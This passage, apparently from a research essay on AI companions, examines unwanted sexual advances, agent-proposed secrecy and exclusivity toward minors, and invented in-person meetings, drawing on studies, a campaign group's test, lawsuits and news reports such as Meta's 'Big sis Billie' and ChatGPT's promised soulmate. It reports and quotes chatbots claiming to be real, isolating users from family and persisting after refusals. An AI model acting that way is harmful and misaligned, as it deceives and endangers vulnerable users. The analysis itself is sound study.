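A review could fall into more than one category. The 93 reviews about advances that led to a paywall typically describe a companion that became romantic or sexual, followed by a prompt to subscribe to continue. Some users received a blurred image they recognised as sexual, then an advertisement for the paid plan. One user got such an offer in the seventh message, from a companion that said it had missed them. Someone has to design a blurred image that leads to a payment page, although a language model can start flirting without anyone planning it.

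We can't tell from these figures how often Replika made unwanted advances. The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative reviews, but we don't know how many users each review stands for. There would be 100 complaints if advances upset 10,000 people and one in 100 wrote a review, or if they upset 1,000 people and one in ten did. People who welcomed an advance had no reason to complain, and the filter for negative reviews removed any praise they wrote. The count of 800 may also be too low, because Namvarpour and colleagues checked the reviews that the model selected from the 35,105 but not the ones it rejected, and the limit on length may have excluded some of the most detailed accounts.

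The reviews are much better evidence about what can go wrong. Some users had chosen "friend" or "brother" as the type of relationship, and Replika made advances anyway. Others said no, told it to stop or downvoted its messages, but the advances continued. In the terms of section 1, these steps went against a stated refusal, and no reading of the user's hints could excuse them. Even some users who paid for the "romantic partner" setting found Replika far more sexual than they wanted. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

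The timing of the complaints suggests that the company's decisions affected how forward Replika was. Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews when male avatars began to send erotic selfies too. The paper's timeline puts this in December 2022, although its text gives December 2023, two months after the data end. The peak came just before the press took up the story, so news coverage can't explain it. Complaints fell substantially after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Other things changed over the same months, including the number of users, but complaints rose and fell closely with the changes to the product.

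Users of other products make similar complaints. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used Maoxiang, a companion app, and had chosen a professor character who could help with her studies. She said he turned every topic into something sexual and, when she asked a question, indulged his fantasies before teaching her anything. She told him she disliked it and they argued, but he did not change. On Character.AI, the companion that sexualised a dinner scene apologised when its user told it to stop, then started again. Both women had agreed to a romance, so an agent can't treat consent to romance as consent to sexual talk.

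### Characters written to flirt

On Character.AI, a person may have written the character's first flirtatious line. Kieserman and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. They found that 63% of the popular characters were written to have an intimate relationship with the user, for example as a husband or a secret crush, compared with 51% of the random sample. Only 5% of the popular characters were plainly not intimate.

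In 26% of the popular descriptions, one party had power over the other, often the character over the user. One such character, with more than 25 million interactions, is a pop star who runs a company and employs the user as his assistant. In his greeting, he flirts with her when she objects to her workload. Anyone who opens that chat has read the premise and chosen it, and so has given ongoing permission for the kind of scene it describes. The popularity of such characters is the best evidence that many people enjoy being pursued, at least in fiction.

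The permission is less clear for the 32% of popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues classed as general. The researchers suspect that some creators intended romance without making it explicit in the description. A user who picks such a character for an adventure may be surprised when it flirts, while its creator may think it is behaving as intended.

The descriptions show what creators wanted from their characters, but the model may add behavior they did not ask for. In a Reddit post, one user asked why a character she had created had turned sexually threatening and would not let her leave his house. She wondered whether it was because she had listed "possessive" among his traits. She had asked for a jealous man in a story, and the model took the trait much further than she intended. A single adjective is weak evidence that a user consents to everything a model might associate with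 it.

### Users who complain about filters

That post comes from *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026), a study of 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationship with an agent. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers named the groups. About 26% of the posts concerned platform rules, and many of these were complaints about filters on romantic and sexual role-play. Another 20% concerned risky or unwanted behaviour by the agents.

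We can't conclude from these posts that more users find agents too reserved than too forward. The second group includes sudden sexual advances, but also companions that forgot their user's name or talked nonsense. The researchers also selected posts by people in relationships with agents, which probably left out people who deleted an app after its first advance. Five communities, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI, supplied 94% of the posts.

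One user complained that he had role-played sex with his companion the month before but now could not even kiss her neck without triggering the filter. Kieserman and colleagues quote a similar complaint about cuddling. These users were initiating the intimacy themselves and wanted the agent to respond. An agent that leaves the first step to the user could still give them what they wanted.

A few users seem to miss the agent's initiative. In Chang and colleagues' collection, one complained that his Replika no longer showed the sexual appetite it once had. He would lose something he wanted under a rule that made the companion wait for him to initiate, unless he could turn on its initiative in advance.

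Filters mostly work on content, so they block a kiss whether the user or the agent starts it. For users who want romance, this is worse than a rule about who initiates, and it can be especially painful when the agent has encouraged the romance. The woman whose romance began with the essay told Chen and Hiniker that her companion on Claude had promised to love her forever, and had told her to bring up this promise with any Claude that became cold. After a safety update, it began to decline her requests for intimate conversation. When she reminded it of the promise, it answered that it could not promise to stay the same because the company could adjust it at any time, as the company already could when the companion made the promise.

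### What users gain

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their romance with an agent had been good for them. Several had turned to an agent because they were lonely, and they valued having a companion that answered at any hour and that they could not burden. One had collapsed in tears on the floor before an exam, certain that no person could or would help, and her companion calmed her down. Another started sharing more of his day with an agent after his family could not comfort him. Many Reddit users in Chang and colleagues' study likewise said their companions supported them through depression, a break-up or isolation.

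It is unclear how much this helped in the long run. One participant felt so much better that he stopped taking his anxiety medication and left therapy. He considered this a benefit, but a doctor might not. Others skipped classes to chat or compared the relationship to a drug. Seven of the sixteen participants broke up with their companions, and five of those seven went back, some because they were lonely again. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how participants would have felt without a companion. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which did have a comparison group, warmer agents had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

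The benefits participants described seldom depended on who had started the romance. The woman with the DeepSeek companion had pleaded with it for days, and she still said that its support made her braver. The woman whose assistant started the romance said that she had become much better at taking her medication. Her case is the best evidence here that a romance started by an agent can help someone. But she said it helped to have somebody who encouraged her and with whom she didn't have to pretend to be well, and an agent can do both without proposing a romance.

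The student who feared dying alone with her cats is a similar case. Her companion kept telling her that she was funnier and cleverer than she thought and should talk to people. When she started college she made many friends, and she gave the companion some credit. By then she had turned the romance into a friendship, which she later ended too. A companion that was only ever a friend could have given her the same encouragement.

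### Which steps to leave to the user

The evidence is strongest for sexual content. Interviews, reviews and Reddit posts all describe unwanted sexual advances on several products, sometimes after a clear refusal. Users who want sexual content seem to have little trouble asking for it, like the man who went straight from talking about his day to sex, so they lose little if the agent waits. We therefore don't need to know the exact rate of unwanted advances to say that an agent should leave this step to the user. If a user then refuses or withdraws, the agent should stop until the user brings it up again. These studies don't include people too shy to ask, but those people could opt in through a setting instead.

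An agent should probably also leave declarations of love and proposals to become a couple to the user, though the evidence for this is thinner. We have only a handful of remembered cases, including at least one where the user was glad, and chat logs from which we can't tell who started the romance. The conclusion therefore rests largely on the argument in section 4. The woman's quarrel with her companion on Claude illustrates a practical reason as well: an agent can't promise lasting love when the company may change it next month. That is a problem even when the user asks for the romance, but an agent that proposes one creates an expectation the user didn't have before.

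Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing romantic or platonic interest in users at all. Their logs give some reason for concern, since such messages often appeared near claims that the chatbot was sentient. But all 19 of their users reported harm, so the study can't show how many people receive affectionate messages without being harmed. Banning platonic interest would also remove some of the friendliness that lonely users value, and banning romantic replies would mean that people who knowingly ask for a romance face the kind of rejection that the DeepSeek user found so painful.

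Of all the forms of intimacy, an agent has the best case for starting emotional closeness. It can ask how a user is coping or tell her that she is better company than she thinks, and she can ignore either remark without consequence. It should be more careful about claiming to need or miss her, because it would then be asking her to look after it. This distinction is the least well tested of all. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning users to agents that offer the same encouragement, with or without claims of attachment, and measuring how lonely the users are and how free they feel to leave.

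## Secrecy and exclusivity that the agent proposes

A user who gets an unwelcome advance from an agent can tell a friend, who may help her decide what to do. She is less likely to tell a friend if the agent has persuaded her to keep the relationship secret or convinced her that nobody else understands her. The evidence that agents do this comes mostly from a test by campaign groups and from lawsuits, so much of it is selective or disputed.

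### Four meanings of "this stays between us"

An agent that says "this stays between us" could mean several things, and only some of them escalate the relationship.

| Term | What the agent does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Does not repeat what the user tells it | "I won't bring this up when your sister uses the tablet." |
| Privacy advice | Helps the user keep information from someone who might misuse it | "Don't give your address to a buyer you haven't met." |
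| Secrecy | Asks the user to hide the relationship or a plan | "Let's not tell your mum about us." |
| Exclusivity | Says that only it understands the user | "Your friends see the mask. I see you." |

Confidentiality restricts the agent and leaves the user free to tell anyone. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida objects that parents can't request access to what a child has told ChatGPT, ABC17 News reports. That is a complaint about confidentiality, since a chatbot can keep a child's messages from her parents without asking her to hide anything. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also objects that ChatGPT's memory lets it simulate a personal connection. A good memory could make a claim of exclusivity more convincing, but an agent can remember a user without claiming exclusivity.

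An agent should be careful about promising to keep a user's confession secret, because the company decides what happens to the messages and the agent can't guarantee that promise. Character.AI's owner, which holds users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, is now in bankruptcy proceedings. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general have asked for this information to be protected in any sale.

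### Why secrecy is a separate kind of escalation

Abusers often rely on secrecy. In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child, and tries to keep other adults from finding out. In coercive control, one partner dominates the other, often by cutting them off from friends, family and money. Both isolate the victim from people who could say that something is wrong, offer help or step in.

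A simple calculation shows how much these people matter. Suppose that three people in a user's life each have a 10% chance per week of noticing that a relationship is harming her. The chance that at least one of them notices within four weeks is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If the user hides the relationship from two of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the average wait until somebody notices rises from under four weeks to ten. If she hides it from all three, nobody notices until she tells them or they find out by accident. The numbers are invented, and real friends also talk to each other, but the harm has longer to build up when fewer people can see it.

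A secret also gets harder to reveal the longer the user keeps it. If she reveals the relationship after six months, she has to explain the lies she told to hide it, perhaps to a husband who will mind the lies more than the relationship itself.

Exclusivity can isolate a user even when nothing is kept secret. A user who believes that her friends don't understand her has little reason to confide in them, even if she is free to. Some claims of exclusivity are easy to recognise, such as those made by the possessive companions that Chen and Hiniker's participants described. A claim like "I'm the only one who really listens" is harder to recognise because it sounds like sympathy.

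An agent can have the same effect as an abuser without sharing an abuser's motives. A model can learn lines about forbidden love from novels, where secret affairs are common, and repeat them to a young user who lives with their parents.

### The test with children's accounts

The most detailed evidence of agents proposing secrecy is ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a test of Character.AI run with Heat Initiative, another campaign group. Adult testers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten characters that would appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that contributed their own ideas and asked questions.

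In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation. The rest concerned violence, mental health and hate speech. The testers did not count secrecy separately, but included hiding a relationship from parents under grooming and keeping other secrets under manipulation.

The categories also combine "suggesting, supporting, or encouraging" secrecy, so they don't distinguish secrecy that a character proposed from secrecy that a tester requested. Readers can make that distinction using the published conversations.

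| Character | Child's age | What the tester had said | What the character did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art Teacher | 12 | That she admired him and his art | Swore her to secrecy, then confessed romantic feelings |
| Rey, from Star Wars | 13 | That she took prescribed antidepressants | Suggested stopping, and coached her to keep her parents from noticing |
| ISFP Boyfriend | 14 | That their parents might not approve | Suggested keeping the relationship secret |
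| Gwen Stacy, from Spider-Man | 14 | That he could sneak his phone into school | Praised the idea and explained how to hide the phone |
| Your Homework Helper | 14 | That it should pose as a school friend when it texted him | Agreed |

The first two characters introduced the secrecy themselves. The boyfriend had at most a hint that secrecy was wanted, because a child who worries about what their parents will think may want help talking to them. In the last two conversations, the tester proposed the deception and the character went along with it. Those are still bad replies to give a 14-year-old, but they are evidence of compliance rather than initiative.

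The art teacher got a promise of secrecy before he revealed the secret. A stepsister character also made a 14-year-old promise not to tell anyone about an idea before explaining what it was. A promise like this can't be informed consent, since the child doesn't know what she is agreeing to hide. Once she finds out, she may feel that telling an adult would break her word.

The objection that these secrets were part of a story is fair for the classmates the art teacher told her not to tell, who don't exist. But by the test in section 1, a line leaves the fiction if it makes a claim that still holds after the scene ends. A child's agreement to deceive her parents about her medication leaves the fiction because her parents and her prescription are real.

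Another character, a 21-year-old artist, pressed a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat" after a filter blocked one of his messages. ParentsTogether Action compares this to predators who move children from a public site to a private one, and asks whether the model was trained on predatory conversations. The request doesn't show whether it was. The chat was already private, so moving would not have hidden anything more from her parents, but the request could still have taught a child to go along with a similar request from a person.

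We can't tell from the test how often real children meet such proposals. The testers raised sensitive subjects in some conversations, selected the more inventive characters for longer ones, and counted flirting and excessive praise as harmful along with much worse behaviour. Both groups were campaigning for children's safety, and they concluded that Character.AI should be for adults only. But they published the transcripts, and a few clear examples are enough to show that popular characters proposed secrecy to users who had said they were children.

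According to the Kentucky Attorney General (2026), Character.AI later announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November 2025, though the state doubts that the company's age checks work. The attorneys general in the bankruptcy case warn that a buyer could reverse the restrictions, which the company adopted voluntarily.

A better test would record who first proposed each secret and whom it excluded. Researchers could give many agents the same message, such as "I'm going to tell my sister about you tonight", and count how often each agent encourages the plan, discourages it or leaves the decision to the user. They could then compare these replies with conversations in which the user never mentions telling anyone.

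### What families and states allege

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT, which he had begun using for schoolwork, drew him away from his family. They quote his conversations with ChatGPT, but chose the quotations to support their case.

In one alleged exchange, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had "seen it all". If ChatGPT wrote this, its claim about itself was false, because it had access only to what Adam had typed or uploaded, while his brother had grown up with him.

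The allegations about secrecy are more serious. A few weeks before he died, Adam told ChatGPT about a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly answered that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about such pain for now. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

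Adam had just said that he wanted someone to find out, and the alleged reply argued against that. On the scale in section 1, this comes close to a step against a stated refusal. A more charitable reading is that ChatGPT was trying to get him to talk rather than leave a sign. It also offered to help him think about who would be safest to tell if he ever wanted to talk to someone. But it presented this as something for later and offered to "keep it just here, just us" as an alternative, in a chat where nobody could come to his room.

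Some of the secrecy also began with Adam. Earlier that month, according to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that no one else knew about his suicide attempts, and ChatGPT thanked him for his trust. An agent that learns of such a danger should help the user tell someone else, even if the user wanted to keep it secret.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot people ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else.

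Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. The complaint itself describes ChatGPT suggesting several times that Adam reach out for help. Even a hundred such suggestions would not make it safe to advise him against telling someone when he was considering it. The court has to decide what caused his death, but an agent should not give that advice even to a user who would ignore it.

States have since made similar allegations. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to give it personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing that information with parents, authorities or friends. OpenAI responded that it has built in protections for children and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average can still include a few very heavy users. The Raines allege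 that their son was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI alleges that a character encouraged 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who later died by suicide, to engage only with it. The state took this example from his mother's 2024 lawsuit, so the two suits are not independent evidence. Character.AI said it would continue to defend its technology and its commitment to safety, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

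Michigan Public (2024) describes another suit against Character.AI, which alleges that a character convinced a 17-year-old that his family did not love him. This could isolate him as much as secrecy or a claim of exclusivity, though it is not quite either. Similarly, in the test with children's accounts, a tester posing as a lonely 13-year-old said that only two people had come to her birthday party, and a character based on Eeyore insisted that they had come to mock her. A child who believed that would have nobody to confide in, even without being asked to keep a secret.

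### Four hard cases

The simplest rule, that an agent must never propose secrecy, would have prevented the worst replies in the test, but it would also forbid some good advice.

Suppose a woman is planning a surprise party for her husband, and the agent suggests keeping the restaurant booking out of their shared calendar. The agent is proposing that she hide a plan from her closest relative, but the secret doesn't isolate her with the agent. The guests all know about the party, and her husband will find out on Saturday and probably be pleased.

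A person planning to leave an abusive partner has a strong need for secrecy. If she says that her partner hits her and reads her phone, the agent should advise her not to announce her plan, even if she hasn't thought of that herself. It may even need to suggest deleting the conversation, so that her partner doesn't find out she has been talking to the agent and she is safer from him. The agent can also help undo her isolation by encouraging her to contact a friend or a domestic violence service from a phone he can't check.

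The agent has heard only her side and could be wrong about her partner. But it is justified in taking her word, because she could be badly hurt if it told her to be open with a violent man. If her partner is innocent, he will learn of her plans later than he would have liked.

A gay teenager in a hostile home needs to hide his sexuality from the people who would usually protect him. If he says his father has threatened to throw him out, the agent can tell him he doesn't have to come out now and can choose whom to tell. Coming out is hard to reverse, and he can still do it later. The agent should also help him find a safe relative, a teacher or a helpline.

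A rule that always sent children to their parents could fail some children badly. In one test, a tester posed as a 13-year-old girl who was struggling with her attraction to other girls and said that her parents had suggested a conversion therapy camp. A character called Lesbian Hotline told her that nothing was wrong with such camps and that she could change her orientation. This advice was dangerous even though the character kept no secret from her parents.

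Telling this teenager "Your parents don't need to know" protects him if the secret is his sexuality and his father is dangerous, but isolates him if the secret is an adult character who calls himself the teenager's boyfriend. The tester who talked to ISFP Boyfriend played a nonbinary 14-year-old who had already come out to family and friends, so the secret that the character proposed protected only the relationship with him.

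Finally, a user may ask the agent not to mention something, such as her miscarriage. The agent should respect this request for confidentiality as far as the product allows, and tell her if it can't guarantee that the subject will never come up. Her safety can still limit the request. For example, if she has asked it not to mention her drinking and later asks whether she can take a sleeping pill, it should bring up the drinking because alcohol could make the pill dangerous. It can do so without telling anyone else.

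### A narrower rule

These cases support a narrower rule. An agent should never propose that a user hide the agent, its messages or a plan in order to protect their relationship. It may suggest keeping something from a particular person if telling that person would put the user at risk or only spoil a harmless surprise. If anyone is in danger, the agent should also help the user find someone else they can tell, so that it isn't the only one who knows.

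The rule permits secrecy about the party, the escape from the violent partner and the teenager's sexuality. It forbids what the art teacher and ISFP Boyfriend did, as well as the alleged reply to Adam Raine about his mother. One difficult talk is weak evidence that she would have harmed him, and even if telling her had been unsafe, the agent should have urged him to tell someone else that night.

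An agent could abuse the exception by supplying the reason itself. It could say "Your mother would only be hurt," which can justify almost any secret. The reason should therefore come from what the user said about the other person before the agent said anything against that person. Otherwise, an agent could spend a month persuading a girl that her friends despise her and then cite her fear of them as grounds for secrecy.

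Some users will choose secrecy themselves. If an adult decides not to tell her husband about her companion, the agent needn't keep raising it. But it should not praise her for hiding the relationship, invent a cover story, or try to stop her if she considers telling him. With a child, the agent should go further and refuse to help deceive the parents, unless the parents are themselves a danger to the child. Your Homework Helper, for example, should have declined to pose as a school friend.

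Exclusivity needs no similar exception, except in fiction that the agent and an adult user have agreed on. A user may be the first to say that only the agent understands him, and he may be right that nobody else has listened so far. The agent can say it is glad the conversations help. But it cannot know that nobody else could understand him, and if he believes that, he may never give anyone the chance.

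## In-person plans that the agent proposes

Whether an in-person plan proposed by an agent is acceptable depends largely on whether the user will be meeting a real person. Isolated users often have good reason to go out and see people, and an agent can encourage them. But some users have gone out at an agent's suggestion to meet someone who did not exist, and one man died on his way to meet an agent.

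### Four kinds of plan

| Plan | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the agent | "I'll be at the café on the corner at six." | Nothing can make this true, because the agent has no body. |
| Meeting someone else, or doing a task, on the agent's word | "Your soulmate will be on the pier at sunset." | The person exists and has agreed to come, or the task is real. |
| Seeing friends or joining a group | "Why not ask your sister to lunch on Sunday?" | The friends or the group exist. |
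| A booking the user asked for | A table for two at seven | The time, place and name are right. |

An invitation to meet the agent is deceptive unless it is plainly fiction, because a user could believe it and travel to a place where nobody is waiting. The invitation can mislead the user even if the model has no intent to deceive.

An agent can still keep someone company at dinner without deceiving them. In an essay on Michigan Public, the NPR newscaster Windsor Johnston describes a restaurant "date" with Javier, a persona she knew was an AI. She talked about missing her husband and briefly felt a connection, but Javier could not feel the breeze or pull out her chair. The evening disappointed her, and she decided not to go on any more AI dates.

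An agent can honestly propose that the user meet a third person. Yenta, a program from Maes's group, introduced real people who shared a rare interest. But a language model has no grounds for promising that a stranger will turn up unless it is connected to a service through which the stranger has agreed to come. When the user has asked for a booking, the main risk is a mistake, which the agent can make less likely by reading the details back before confirming.

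### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had stopped working after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, draws on a transcript of about a thousand words, provided by his family, of his Facebook Messenger conversations with the chatbot "Big sis Billie".

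Users create most of the personas on Meta's platforms, but Meta wrote this one as a variant of a character it had made with the model Kendall Jenner. Billie introduced itself as "your older sister and confidante".

| What Wongbandue had done | What Billie did next | Degree of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the letter "T" | Began to flirt | Unprompted |
| Invited his "sister" to visit him and promised her a wonderful time | Asked whether he meant a sisterly sleepover or something more | Inferred from a hint |
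| Said she was sweet and that he wouldn't die before he met her | Confessed feelings that went beyond a sister's | Inferred from a hint |
| Asked to wait and see, and to meet first | Offered to come to New Jersey that weekend | Taken first by the user, though Billie chose the date |
| Put this off and offered to visit her instead | Said she lived a 20-minute drive away and could leave her door unlocked | Taken first by the user |
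| Asked repeatedly whether she was real | Said she was real, and blushing because of him | Unprompted, since he had not asked for a false answer |
| Asked where she lived | Gave an address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss | Address requested; kiss against his request to wait |

Billie introduced the romance. A persona offered as an older sister does not have advance permission to flirt, and Horwitz reports that Wongbandue never said he wanted romantic role-play or physical intimacy. His remark about not dying before they met was affectionate, but he had been addressing Billie as his sister. When Billie said it had feelings for him, he tried to slow things down.

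It is harder to say who started the plan to meet. Wongbandue invited Billie before it proposed a visit, and he was also the first to suggest that he travel. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says the chatbot "convinced him to travel to New York", which is too simple. Billie turned a vague invitation into a definite plan, with a weekend, an unlocked door and an address.

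But his invitation doesn't excuse Billie's replies. An agent can give a user the romance he asks for, at least in words, but it can't meet him in person. He also seems to have believed he was inviting a woman, so he never gave informed consent to the trip. Whether an agent may go along with a plan to meet therefore doesn't depend on who suggested it. Billie should have answered the first invitation by saying that it was a program and could not come.

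On 25 March 2025, Wongbandue packed a suitcase for New York. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife then distracted him with errands and hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the station at 8:45 that evening, fell near a car park about half an hour later, and died on 28 March.

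He would not say who he was going to see, although Billie had not asked him to keep the visit secret, at least in the messages Horwitz quotes. His wife suspected that someone planned to rob him. The family didn't find the messages until the next day, when it was too late to tell him that Billie was a chatbot.

He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train to meet Billie. He had no other reason to be there, although a man in his condition could have fallen on any errand. His daughter thinks he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if Billie had not said it was real. He had asked Billie whether it was real before he left, and a truthful answer would have done nothing worse to Meta than end a flirtation.

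### What Reuters found four months later

Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. The personas moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life and routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person unprompted and assured the user that they were real people. Billie suggested a date at Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

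The reporter's tests show that the proposals to meet did not depend on one man's confusion and were not limited to one persona. They are also evidence against the idea that the persona made such plans only with users who raised the subject, as Wongbandue had by inviting Billie first. Horwitz does not say how many chats the reporter held or how many ended in an invitation, so we can't calculate a rate, and a reporter may keep a flirtatious chat going longer than most users would.

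Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. Its internal standards (see section 9) did not restrict chatbots' claims to be real or their proposals to meet in person.

### A soulmate who never came

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT twice sent Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, to meet a woman who did not exist. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate* (Bond, 2026) quotes from transcripts that Small shared with NPR. Small had used ChatGPT to work on screenplays, but it began telling her about her past lives and said she would soon be united with a soulmate she had known in 87 of them.

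ChatGPT set the first meeting for 27 April, just before sunset, at a bench in a nature reserve near Santa Barbara. Small visited the reserve beforehand and could not find the bench. ChatGPT then said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Small asked on the evening of the meeting whether the woman would really come, and ChatGPT answered that it was "absolutely sure".

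After sunset, ChatGPT dropped its persona, Solara, and apologised if it had led her to believe that something would happen in real life. It soon resumed the persona and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready. On 24 May she waited at a bookstore in Los Angeles, where ChatGPT had promised a meeting at 3:14 p.m. When nobody came, she stopped believing it.

Small says that she never prompted any role-play. CBS News traces the change to when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. It said a year and a half, but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small already believed in past lives and wanted to hear more, so some of what followed may have built on hints from her. But neither report quotes her asking for a date or a place, so the two appointments appear to have been unprompted.

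Small took the precautions a careful person would, inspecting the meeting place and asking whether the woman was real. The missing bench was evidence against the story, but ChatGPT explained it away, and later did the same with the woman's failure to appear. Someone alone with an agent can't easily test its claims if it can revise them after every failure. An agent that discovers it has sent a user to a meeting that could not happen should at least never arrange another.

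OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model Small was using, and told CBS News that it trains its models to recognise distress and guide users towards real-world support.

### The allegations about Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the suit's claim that Gavalas spoke to Gemini as his "AI wife" and came to believe the chatbot was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

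The suit alleges that Gemini twice sent Gavalas to a storage centre near the airport. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* describes an alleged mission in late September to intercept a humanoid robot that was to become Gemini's body. Gavalas went there armed with knives, but no truck arrived. On 1 October, Gemini allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin. Jargon's (2026) *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* reports that, according to the suit, Gemini gave him a door code and told him to leave when it didn't work. The suit claims that Gemini then persuaded him he could join it only by dying.

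If these allegations are true, the plan to be together continued despite the agent's lack of a body, which became the reason for the trips.

The accounts differ on how much Gavalas prompted. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the suit's claim that Gemini took on a persona he "had never requested or initiated". But NDTV, summarizing a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 4,700 messages, says that he repeatedly steered the conversation back to the fiction and that Gemini named real companies and locations at his request. Gemini may have started the romance, and Gavalas may have asked for the places. Even if he did, an agent should not give a man who believes in such a mission a place to carry it out.

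Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. In May 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that chatbot outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In July it added that the First Amendment protects the use of expressive tools like Gemini (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). The court could decide the motion on these arguments without settling who proposed the trips.

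### Why the warning at the top did not help

Wongbandue's chat began with a notice that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Billie's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, but Billie's picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic.

The notice was also too general, because a reader would have had to infer from "some may be inaccurate" that the woman and the apartment did not exist. Billie's claim to be real was specific, came later and answered a question he had just asked, so he had good reason to give it more weight than the notice.

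A warning would have been more useful when he asked whether Billie was real, and again when he asked for the address. But even a timely warning can fail if the agent then goes back to the story. Jargon reviewed transcripts of Gavalas's chats and reports that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in fictitious role-play, but the scenario then resumed. ChatGPT's apology to Small had no lasting effect either, because Solara came back with a new excuse.

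An agent that has proposed meeting in person has to cancel the plan as well as correct what it said about itself. It could say, "I'm a program. Nobody will be at that address, so please don't go." It should then stick to this, even if the user is upset and asks it to resume the story.

### What role-play changes

In a detective story that the user has set up, a character can tell her to be at the docks at midnight, because she knows she won't actually go. Setting the story in a real city does no harm, and a rule against all fictional meetings would spoil many plots.

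An invitation is no longer only part of the story when it gives the user something to do in her own life, such as keeping next Saturday free or driving to a storage centre. Real places need care because they can make a story more convincing. The Gavalas family's lawyer argues that real addresses made the story more convincing to Jonathan, because he might have realised it was false if he had found no building there. If a user asks about trains, says she is packing or wants to know whether the character is real, the agent should step out of the story and tell her that nobody will be there. This briefly interrupts the scene for a user who was only playing along.

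A Google representative called Gavalas's conversation fantasy role-play, according to the Miami Herald. The suit alleges that Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were role-playing and that Gemini said no. The reminders in the transcripts and this denial could both be genuine, since he talked to Gemini for about two months. But when a user has to ask whether a conversation is role-play, the agent can no longer assume that he has agreed to role-play.

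### A default that does not depend on spotting confusion

Wongbandue's case suggests that agents should not be free to propose fictional meetings, even if they are trained to stop when a user seems confused. He told Billie that he had had a stroke and was confused, which is as clear a sign as an agent is likely to get, but the flirting continued.

Most signs are weaker. His messages were often garbled, but so are messages from people typing in a second language or on a small screen. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away, so an agent would have had to recognise his condition from a short chat before any doctor had assessed it. Other users give even less warning. Gavalas had no documented history of mental-health problems, according to the suit, and Small had trained as a crisis hotline counsellor.

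Suppose that 1% of a million users would take an agent's invitation to meet in person literally, and that a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would miss 2,000 people who might set out to meet the agent. Of the 57,500 people it flagged, only 8,000, or about 14%, would be at risk. These numbers are invented, but any detector will miss some people, and it will raise many false alarms if few users are at risk.

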